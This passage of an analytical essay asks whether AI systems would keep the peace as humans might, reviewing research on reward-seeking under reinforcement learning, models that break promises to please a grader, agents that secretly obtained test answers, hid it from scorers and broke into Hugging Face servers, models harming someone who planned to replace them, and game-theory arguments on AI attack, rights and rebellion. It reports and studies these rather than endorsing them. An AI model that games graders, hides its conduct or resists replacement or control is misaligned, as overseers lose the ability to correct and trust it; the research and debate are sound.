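These children would probably commit fraud and exploit people much more than other engineered humans would, and some might try to seize power. The increase in the risk of war seems smaller than for psychopathic emulations, because the children couldn't copy themselves or restore a backup after dying, and their parents would have years to notice that something was wrong. The engineered case therefore gives premise 2 more support than the emulation case does, but that extra support comes from the children's bodies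 and long childhoods, which AI systems don't have.

Restoring only one of the missing motives might not be enough. Byrnes argues that a powerful agent with sympathy but no drive to follow norms could drug people to make them happy, whether or not they agreed. The engineered children, if they had the drive but no sympathy, might follow their own group's norms and treat everyone else badly. Someone who says that newcomers would be safe because they share "human values" should therefore specify which values are needed for safety.

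### What a defender of premise 2 can still say

A defender can object that the word "psychopath" brings to mind murderers from films. A more neutral description would be people who feel no guilt but understand their own long-term interests. Many readers might then expect them to behave like business rivals, who sue each other and look for loopholes but don't go to war. The objection is reasonable, so a strong reaction to the altered cases shouldn't count for much by itself.

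Institutions can also make selfish people report each other. Suppose the five officials plan to steal $10 million, or $2 million each. If the government pays $3 million to the first one who reports the plot, each does better by reporting it. Competition authorities already similarly reduce or waive penalties for the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel.

But the government has to pay the reward, and if everyone in it is selfish too, they might prefer to take a share of the $10 million. Byrnes's point about enforcers is therefore the most serious problem for premise 2. The government could still keep its promise if it expected to need informants again, or if a rival could punish it for cheating. If everyone is selfish, peace requires several powerful groups that each benefit from enforcing the rules, and it could collapse if they all agreed to rob someone too weak to resist.

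A reader of the 2024 exchange suggested corporations and states as evidence that such a system can work, since they pursue their own interests quite ruthlessly, yet institutions usually get useful behaviour out of them. Byrnes replied that the people who run them want breathable air and a liveable planet, and that companies already influence the rules they must follow. The example therefore shows only that institutions can control selfish organisations when people run both.

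A defender can therefore keep a narrower version of premise 2, in which the losses from war can restrain newcomers without human motives as long as someone is able and willing to impose those losses. Among people, the norm-following drive readily supplies much of that willingness. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that evolution gave us our social instincts and that future AI will lack them unless developers learn how to build them in. If he is right, premise 3 requires both heavy losses from war and enforcers whom the AIs can't defeat, bribe or replace.

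## How humanlike are the motives of today's AI systems?

Byrnes expects future AI to lack human social instincts. But developers train today's systems on an enormous amount of text by people who have those instincts, and the systems may have picked up some of the writers' motives.

"Humanlike" can mean three things. A system can talk like a person, as a station announcement does when it apologises for a late train. It can predict what people will do, as a police negotiator does with a kidnapper whose aims she detests. Or it can want what people want, such as to keep a promise to a friend even if the friend would never find out it was broken.

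An AI could be peaceful for the reason Byrnes thinks people are only if it wants what people want. Someone who talks warmly and predicts people well but doesn't care about them would be good at swindling them. Today's leading systems clearly talk like people, and they could hardly predict human writing so well without predicting people to some extent, but what they want is disputed.

### How predicting text could produce a character

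A network can predict the next word of a letter more accurately if it can infer what sort of person is writing. "I was so sorry to hear about your father" will continue differently in a letter from an old friend than in one from the father's bank. Pretraining therefore pushes the network to represent many kinds of writer. Developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. On this view, the assistant is a loose imitation of a person, with motives drawn from the real and fictional people in the training text.

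Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training changed a model's whole character. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It told a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft as a way to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. When they later trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, it began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

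The bird result suggests that the network inferred from the old names who was speaking, and then answered as that person would on other subjects too. If the new training had simply damaged the model's earlier safety training, that could explain the first result but not this one, because there is nothing unsafe about an old name for a pipit.

Researchers have also found traces of such traits inside networks. They compare a network's internal activity on examples with and without a trait, such as flattery, and use the difference to strengthen or weaken the trait. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, cautions that this method lets researchers influence behaviour but doesn't explain everything that a model's concept of, say, "evil" includes.

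These results suggest that AI systems take on recognisably human characters, but that those characters can change in ways a person's would not. A few weeks of writing bad code would not make an engineer start admiring Hitler, and it would not do so to an emulation of a kind engineer either. If a small amount of training can replace an AI system's character, its good behaviour today is weaker evidence of how it will behave next year than a person's would be.

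### Would a good imitation of people be safe?

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and a good learner would not make such an obvious mistake.

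A simple bound shows how much the argument asks of the imitation. Suppose that, in any situation, the chance that the system does something differs from a person's by at most *e*. If a person would do something terrible with probability *h*, then

system's chance of doing it ≤ *h* + *e*

If *h* is one in a million and *e* is one in a thousand, the system is at most about a thousand times as dangerous as the person, and the risk of disaster on any one occasion is still at most about one in a thousand. Over a thousand separate opportunities, however, the bound allows a chance of disaster as high as about 63 percent. So the imitation has to be extremely accurate in the situations where a disaster is possible.

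AI systems can learn from text how people behave at home and in politics, but nobody who wrote that text could overpower everyone else on Earth. Systems therefore have the least human behavior to imitate in situations where they could do so. A critic of the paper objected that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, so the fact that none has doesn't show how many would want to.

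A defender of the argument replied that few people want that much power. On this view, someone who suddenly received $10 million would put it in an index fund rather than risk it in pursuit of $10 trillion, and a good imitator of humans would share this preference. The critic agreed that most people value extra money less as they get richer, but thought many would take the $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could do so safely. Neither had data, though the critic would have been surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take it.

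Both the defender and the critic were fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction even if they had total power. The defender's reason was that powerful people like praise and would have nobody left to praise them. The argument is therefore much better evidence against extinction than against a violent takeover, which could leave most people alive and oppressed. The critic also thought that AIs that imitate humans would probably be safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make them very powerful.

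A perfect imitation of one person would behave like an emulation of that person, so imitation can make an AI at most as trustworthy as an emulation. If we don't know what a decent accountant would do with absolute power, we don't know what a perfect imitation of her would do with it either. All leading developers now also train their AI systems in ways that go beyond imitation.

### What Barnett saw in GPT-4

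In April 2024, Barnett thought the best evidence about AI motives came from systems like GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time. After dozens of hours of testing, he judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans. Its moral reasoning held up even on thought experiments so strange that they almost certainly weren't in its training text. He found it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour had generalised as it would in a person than that the model understood human morality without caring about it.

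He also expected people to use each well-behaved model to help train a slightly smarter one. Ryan Greenblatt replied that, by this reasoning, people could use the far weaker GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate models. He said researchers had tried such chains and found no benefit for judging a chatbot's answers.

GPT-4 is several generations old. Since its release, developers have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, and researchers have found ways to test the possibility that Barnett set aside.

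### What reinforcement learning favours

In much of today's reinforcement learning, a program checks only the model's final answer. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* notes that training therefore gives the same reinforcement to any attempt that reaches the right answer, whether honestly or by cheating. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, models trained on four games built with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

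Equations from evolutionary biology describe how a trait spreads under this kind of training. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's attempts show some trait, such as trying to guess what the checking program looks for. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of *r*₁, and the others earn *r*₀. In a simple version of the model, the trait spreads at a rate proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

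Training can't spread a trait that never appears in a model's attempts, however much reward it would earn. For the same advantage in reward, a trait found in half of all attempts spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1 percent of them. Human text contains a lot of both honesty and cunning, so a pretrained model can start with some of each. Training then favours whichever earns more reward.

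Training can also spread traits that don't contribute to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which rewards depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. Similarly, if a model's most successful attempts at programming happened to be its most ruthless ones, training could make it more ruthless even if ruthlessness hadn't helped it succeed.

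How much of a model's original character survives reinforcement learning is an empirical question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 318 training runs to study how behaviour changes during this process. A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but the frequency of a given behaviour could change dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model starts with influence the ones it ends up with.

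Training an AI on many kinds of task may favour a reward-seeking motivation. Redwood Research uses "motivation" for a pattern inside a network that favours whatever actions the model predicts will bring about a certain result, which in this case is a high score. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of puzzle, a trick for that puzzle can raise the score in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick for one kind can help in only 100 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000.

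In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues generalised this idea in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They developed a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several models and training methods. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

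This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that AI's motives will stay close to human ones, because developers need varied training to make their systems generally useful.

### Reward-seeking in o3

It is hard to tell whether a model is honest because its developers want honesty or because honesty earns a high score, since both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

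Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what others wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

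Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. This is how often the copies broke it:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader cared only about the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. Some copies spelled out the conflict in their reasoning and then sided with the grader. The 87 percent was also close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had read any of the documents. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

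The team also ran a larger experiment on morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They made 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, using documents that described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more. The results changed much less between versions when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, such as users and leadership, so the later versions had not just become better at absorbing whatever they read. The trend towards siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

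Nobody ran the test on people, who might also break more promises if they thought their boss cared only about results. But many people in the private dice experiments were honest even though nobody could catch them. The late version of o3 looks more like the robot in Byrnes's example, which follows a rule to be seen following it.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the public version of o3 had further training. But they list signs of the same tendency in newer systems. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that it was thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled attempts, even when neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned one. A model can therefore take its grader into account without mentioning it in writing.

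### Does learning to cheat change the whole character?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might come to behave worse in general, as the model trained to write insecure code did. Results so far conflict, and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* compares several of them. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat in real training environments, and it went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This fits the idea that a network infers a character from its own behaviour, since cheating suggests a bad character only when it breaks a rule.

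In August 2026, Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, got a different result. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, full of faulty or impossible tasks. The model learned to cheat readily. But when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, or urged it to escape onto the internet, it refused as reliably as the normal version. It complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

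This model seems to have had one set of motives for conversation and another for graded work. People also behave differently at work and at home, but few would help a terrorist to get a better performance review. The comparison argument depends heavily on which set of motives would guide an AI with real power. An AI running a company or an army would carry out long tasks with measurable results, which is much closer to graded work than to conversation.

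An incident in the summer of 2026 showed what such motives can lead to outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents. Nobody had given them a way to communicate, but they found one, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to the Hindustan Times. They worked out how to get the answers to their tests, then spent days hiding this in case a human scorer disqualified them. Some agents later broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

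In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method for training AI on human feedback, says that the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. He thinks the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

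The incident weakens one of Barnett's reasons for optimism, that AIs might be too poorly coordinated to act as a group. These agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. But they did so to get good marks, and there is no sign that they wanted to harm anyone or to rule. Barnett could fairly say that he expects most misaligned AIs to be like this, rather than like the conquerors people usually imagine. A critic could reply that Hugging Face didn't consent to any of it, and that the agents stole because it was easier than trading.

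### Can developers train a better character?

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems will harm people to protect themselves. In these tests, a model works for a fictional company and learns that someone plans to replace it. Models from several developers have sometimes chosen to harm that person. These tests alone can't show whether a model has anything like a human wish to survive. It might be playing a threatened employee or a rogue computer from a film, or removing an obstacle to its assigned task. If it had real tools, a model that was only playing a role would do the same damage as one that wanted to survive.

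If models get their motives from characters, training them on better characters should improve their behaviour. Jon Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. The model seems to have learned more from reasons and examples of good character than from being shown the right answers.

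In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. They report that the models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. So whether reinforcement learning pushes a model away from human values depends on what developers reward.

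But good character may not carry over to graded work. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the experiment by Qi and colleagues, Claude kept refusing requests in ordinary conversation but complied once it expected a grade.

The improvements on tests are also hard to interpret. A test of good behaviour measures only what a model does while being tested, and a model that wants high scores has reason to behave well then. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could pass the same tests as one that really cares about behaving well. In earlier work, some of them found that training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

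Awareness of testing may also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Perhaps they thought the warnings in the tests were part of a puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, even if they can't show what motives any model has.

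Reading a model's motives from its internal activity would be more convincing than inferring them from its behaviour. Qureshi describes "activation oracles", language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. In principle, an oracle could reveal a plan to deceive even when the other model's behaviour looked harmless.

### Between an emulation and a stranger

| | Emulation | Today's leading AI systems | Agent with no human motives |
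|---|---|---|---|
| Talks like a person | Yes | Yes | If that is useful |
| Predicts people | As well as the original person did | Often very well | If that is useful |
| Wants what people want | As much as the original person did | Apparently, in ordinary conversation; much less clearly when it expects a score | No |

Both an emulation and an agent with no human motives could talk like a person and predict what people do. Barnett therefore learned something from his many hours of conversation with GPT-4, but less than he thought. Claude refused to help a terrorist even after thorough training in how to cheat, which is hard to explain if nothing like a human value was guiding it.

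Today's systems probably lie somewhere in between, closer to the accountant's imperfect copy than to the accountant. They have learned much of human morality and act on it in most ordinary situations. But they hold to it less firmly than people do, and training for high scores has given at least some of them a competing motive.

Wanting a high score is not in itself a reason to attack humanity. A model that cares only about its score on the present task needs very little from us and gains nothing from what happens after the task ends. Satisfying it would take fewer resources than satisfying most humans, so there would be many deals that both sides could accept. But it would have no reason to stay peaceful once its score no longer depended on people. Højmark and colleagues note that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the grading process.

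Stronger systems could have less humanlike motives. Developers are still increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, which reduces the influence of the original human text. Some motives that this training could favour would last longer than a single task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the example of an AI that wants people to keep using it, whatever its score. Such an AI would have a lasting reason to resist replacement. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant doubted that training on short tasks would produce plans for sneaky power-seeking, since these would take too long to bring any benefit. The reply was that training meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too.

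An AI's motives could also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. That copy might then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory, so the initial change might need to happen only once.

Stronger systems could instead become more humanlike. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that teaching with reasons and stories generalizes better than drills, developers may learn to give a system a stable character before training it for high scores, and to reward it for keeping that character. A system that understood people better would have a clearer idea both of what its developers meant by honesty and of what its grader could detect. Whether it used that knowledge to cheat would depend on which motive its training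 had made stronger.

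## Would legal rights and fair treatment make peace more likely?

An AI could have human motives and still want to fight the company that owned it. People usually imagine engineered humans as citizens who earn wages, own homes and can go to court, and they tend to imagine much the same life for emulations. But AI systems are property, and their owners can copy, retrain or delete them at will. Someone who expects peace with emulations and war with AI may be reacting to this legal difference rather than to where each gets its motives.

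One way to find out is to change an AI's legal status and keep everything else the same. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a company that builds Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers, in 2080. Because Emma is a blend of many people, she is not strictly an emulation, but her mind works much like a human one. The company sells her labour, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes. She cannot vote, own property or sign a contract.

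Many people who expect free emulations to keep the peace would probably expect Emma to rebel if she got the chance. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners, and by 1804 they had founded Haiti. Ordinary human values are enough to explain their revolt. Being owned gives people a strong reason to fight, but owners can use their control to stop them. Most enslaved people never took part in a large revolt, largely because revolts usually failed and the punishments were terrible.

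Premise 1, that human newcomers would mostly trade and compromise, is therefore much less convincing if someone owns the newcomers. If unfree emulations would fight and free ones wouldn't, then giving AI legal rights might also make it more peaceful, provided it had something to gain from those rights.

### Why ownership could lead to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that today's law makes war likely between humans and AI systems that can plan, have partly different goals from ours, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein also wrote *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

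A company whose AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals would prefer one that shares 80 percent, so it will retrain or replace the AI it has. The company would see this as routine software maintenance, but it would stop the AI from achieving its own goals. If the AI resisted, the police and the government would side with the company, so the AI would have a reason to disable them too. The company would benefit from replacing the AI while exposing everyone to the risk of this conflict.

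In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side chooses whether to attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. An attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop humans from interfering. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

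The AI and humans are in a prisoner's dilemma, which is also a commitment problem. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could get 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

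Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

The model's result depends only on the order of the numbers, which Salib and Goldstein chose without measuring anything. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, perhaps because the AI needed human technicians and people needed the AI to run their power grid. Each side would then prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and say they used this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model explains well how ownership could cause a war, but it is weak evidence that ownership would cause one.

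### Which rights would help

The most obvious right to give an AI is a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein think this kind of protection would be too fragile on its own. In their example, people still make the AI work for them, but the law forces them to treat it better, which in effect transfers to the AI some of the 5,000 they get from dominating it while it is peaceful. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. So the transfer has to be between 1,000 and 2,000. If dominating a peaceful AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer would satisfy both conditions.

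The AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, because every improvement in its treatment costs people something.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them (tort rights). Courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Property rights would let the AI keep its computing time, and tort rights would stop people from threatening to damage the AI unless it accepted a worse deal.

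In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, both sides have earned more than the 5,000 they could have gained from a successful attack. Trade therefore gives each side a selfish reason not to attack.

This works only if both sides expect trade to last. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, trading is worth 3/(1 − *q*) on average, where *q* is the chance of another round. That is at least 5,000 only if

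*q* ≥ 0.9994

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with *q* below 0.9994, no number of trades would be enough. They accept that the game must have no fixed end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack just before it, then just before the other side did, and so on back to the beginning.

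### How long would people have something to sell?

An AI that could do every job better than people might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because that half hour would cost her $500 in lost work. The accountant is slower but has a comparative advantage, which means the accountant gives up less by doing the job than the lawyer would.

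They then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip to look for primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them takes few chips away from the search. If the AI is short of energy, however, people compete with it for the same resource. It would then do better to seize the world's power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, let humans starve.

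There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the traders in these studies had human motives, and none could replace their trading partners with copies of themselves. The studies are therefore better evidence about free emulations in their early years than about AI.

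Mutual attack also remains possible after AI gets rights, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose that lasting peace is worth *V* to each side. A side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of more than

1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

Each side has to be about 91 percent sure that the other will keep the peace if *V* is 5,100, but only about 17 percent sure if *V* is 10,000. Large gains from trade would therefore make peace much less vulnerable to suspicion. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights before AI becomes dangerous, because rights granted when people have little to fear from it would be a more convincing sign of good intentions.

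### More than two players, more than one round

Critics of the model object that humans and AI would not be two unified players making a single choice. A company that retrains its AI isn't choosing war on behalf of humanity, and may not realise it is taking any risk. The AI could also refuse to work, ask for better terms or try to escape without hurting anyone. Each side could watch how the other responded to a small dispute before deciding whether to start a large one.

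Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war between countries make the same simplification. They add that the first AI system of this kind might have millions of copies with identical goals, which could act as one. The simplification is therefore plausible for AIs, but it describes humans poorly. Some companies might respect an AI's rights while others ignored them, and if any company could have the AI deleted, the AI would have to judge humans by the worst company.

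Division among AIs could make peace easier to keep. AIs would need property rights to hold savings in human banks, and those savings would give them the same reason to protect the banking system that Hanson hopes emulations would have.

### Where should the legal line be?

Barnett made a similar proposal in December 2024, citing an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's paper. He expects misaligned AI agents to appear before any is strong enough to take over. An AI whose owner could modify it at any moment would have a reason to hide its goals or try to escape. If it could own property and sign contracts, it could pursue many of those goals openly. Barnett would keep some controls on AI and would not grant every right an AI asked for. He also thinks people would lose little under the policy if AIs turned out to share our goals, because the AIs could give their earnings to people.

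Commenting on Barnett's essay, Byrnes compared this to giving burglars our money so they no longer have to sneak around. He argued that an AI will look for ways to break any law it would gain by breaking. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it can own property, and more still if it can also start pandemics. Most people feel that an AI would naturally resent a ban on owning property but accept a ban on making pathogens. Byrnes thinks this feeling comes from our experience of other humans.

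Barnett replied that where the line is drawn affects how many AIs have good reason to cross it. A paperclip maker with roughly human abilities would risk imprisonment or deactivation if it stole, and it couldn't make paperclips while switched off. He expects it would do better by buying or manufacturing paperclips if it could trade legally. He made an exception for AIs that want to steal for the sake of stealing, but he thinks these would be rare.

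Both are partly right. Suppose a crime would gain an AI an amount *G*. If people caught it, with probability *c*, it would lose everything it had, worth *W*. The crime pays on average if

(1 − *c*)*G* > *cW*

An AI that expects deletion anyway has a *W* near zero, so it can expect to gain from almost any crime. If rights raise *W* to 100 and people catch 40 percent of offenders, it can expect to gain only from crimes worth more than about 67. This supports Barnett. But in Byrnes's pandemic example, the AI expects to double its wealth, so *G* equals *W*, and a 40 percent chance of getting caught wouldn't deter it however rich it is. Rights would therefore do most to prevent small thefts and escape attempts, and least to prevent crimes whose rewards grow with the criminal's wealth. Byrnes added that even if only a tiny fraction of AIs would benefit from a pandemic, they would be enough to cause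 one.

### Would rights speed up the loss of human influence?

Rights could make peace more likely and still leave people with a much smaller share of the world's income. Suppose AI systems produce 90 percent of that income. People would receive all of it if they owned the systems, but if the systems kept what they earned, people might be left with little more than the other 10 percent and whatever they could charge for land, computers and electricity. Hanson expects humans to retire rich because they would start out owning everything, but AI systems that owned themselves would be a large exception. Barnett regards such a peaceful decline as acceptable, but many people who want to avoid a war would not.

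Greater wealth could also make a later war more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that keeps the peace at first, uses its earnings to become far stronger, and attacks once it no longer needs or fears people. They answer that war would almost certainly happen without rights anyway, so granting rights could hardly make war more likely and would at worst delay it.

They recognise that the delayed war could be harder for people to win, but their answer still relies heavily on the first model, in which war is the only equilibrium. If peace is possible without rights, the trade-off from granting them is less favourable. For example, suppose rights cut the chance of war from 40 to 25 percent but raise the AI's chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 percent. The chance that humans fight and lose then rises from 20 to 22.5 percent.

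To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to record how they use computing power, give regulators copies of their weights, and get human approval before improving themselves. The law could also ban them from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would have to reflect how much power an AI could gain from a violation, even if the violation had done no harm yet. An AI with property could pay a fine, but one that already expected to be deleted would have little to lose by breaking the rules.

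Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people could prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would harm an AI much more than it would harm people, so the AI would have more to lose from war. But it might give the AI a reason to disable the system first, just as an off switch might.

A human citizen would find most of these duties intolerable. Salib and Goldstein doubt that AIs should have a general right to privacy, to reproduce or to improve themselves, and they make no firm recommendation about voting. An AI under their scheme would be much freer than Emma but would not have the life people imagine when they predict peace with emulations.

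### What safety measures would do to an emulated person

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would make peace more likely, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems feel anything. Barnett adds a claim about justice, that it seems arbitrary to put human preferences ahead of those of equally sophisticated AIs. Bradley and Saad are mainly concerned with justice, and they use Emma to ask what it would be like for a being that matters morally to go through the process that makes it safe.

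Emma's company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, then watches to see whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, alters her mind and tests her again. It exposes her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her loyalty survives them. For office work, it restores her to a state in which she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. By the time she is ready for mass release, the testing has taken more than ten billion subjective years, spread over many copies.

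Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs in this treatment: creation for bad reasons, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Many would be hard to remove without making the testing less effective. For example, testers must deceive Emma to see how she behaves when she wrongly thinks she is free.

They also consider how the company might defend itself. It could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall, but benefiting someone doesn't entitle you to harm her, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. It could train her to consent, but it would have to start the training without her consent. It could argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise build emulations first, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

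This matters even if we are unsure whether Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, ten billion years of testing would mean an expected 100 million years of mistreating someone like us. The case for today's systems is less clear because they do not copy a brain. But Bradley and Saad argue that highly capable near-term successors could also deserve moral consideration. They conclude that developers should delay creating such beings until they can treat them ethically. They do not recommend releasing such beings without safety measures.

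Mistreatment could also make peace harder to reach, because after thousands of staged escapes, Emma would have even more reason than today's AI systems to distrust a generous offer. But if the brainwashing worked perfectly, she would never rebel, so owned emulations could be peaceful even while being terribly wronged.

### Should an AI person be safe?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that it would be wrong to create such a perfectly loyal person even if she were happy. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. By an AI person he means one with moral standing similar to a human's. His argument has two premises:

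1. Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.

It follows that no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Schwitzgebel uses the example of Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants nothing more than to serve the child she belongs to. He finds her devotion beautiful but thinks building her would be an atrocity, because she can't see that she matters as much as the child does. A soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but one who dies to spare a friend a 5 percent risk of death has failed to value his own life properly. A fully aligned AI would have to make the same sacrifice as the second soldier if people wanted it to. Schwitzgebel accepts that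 classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree.

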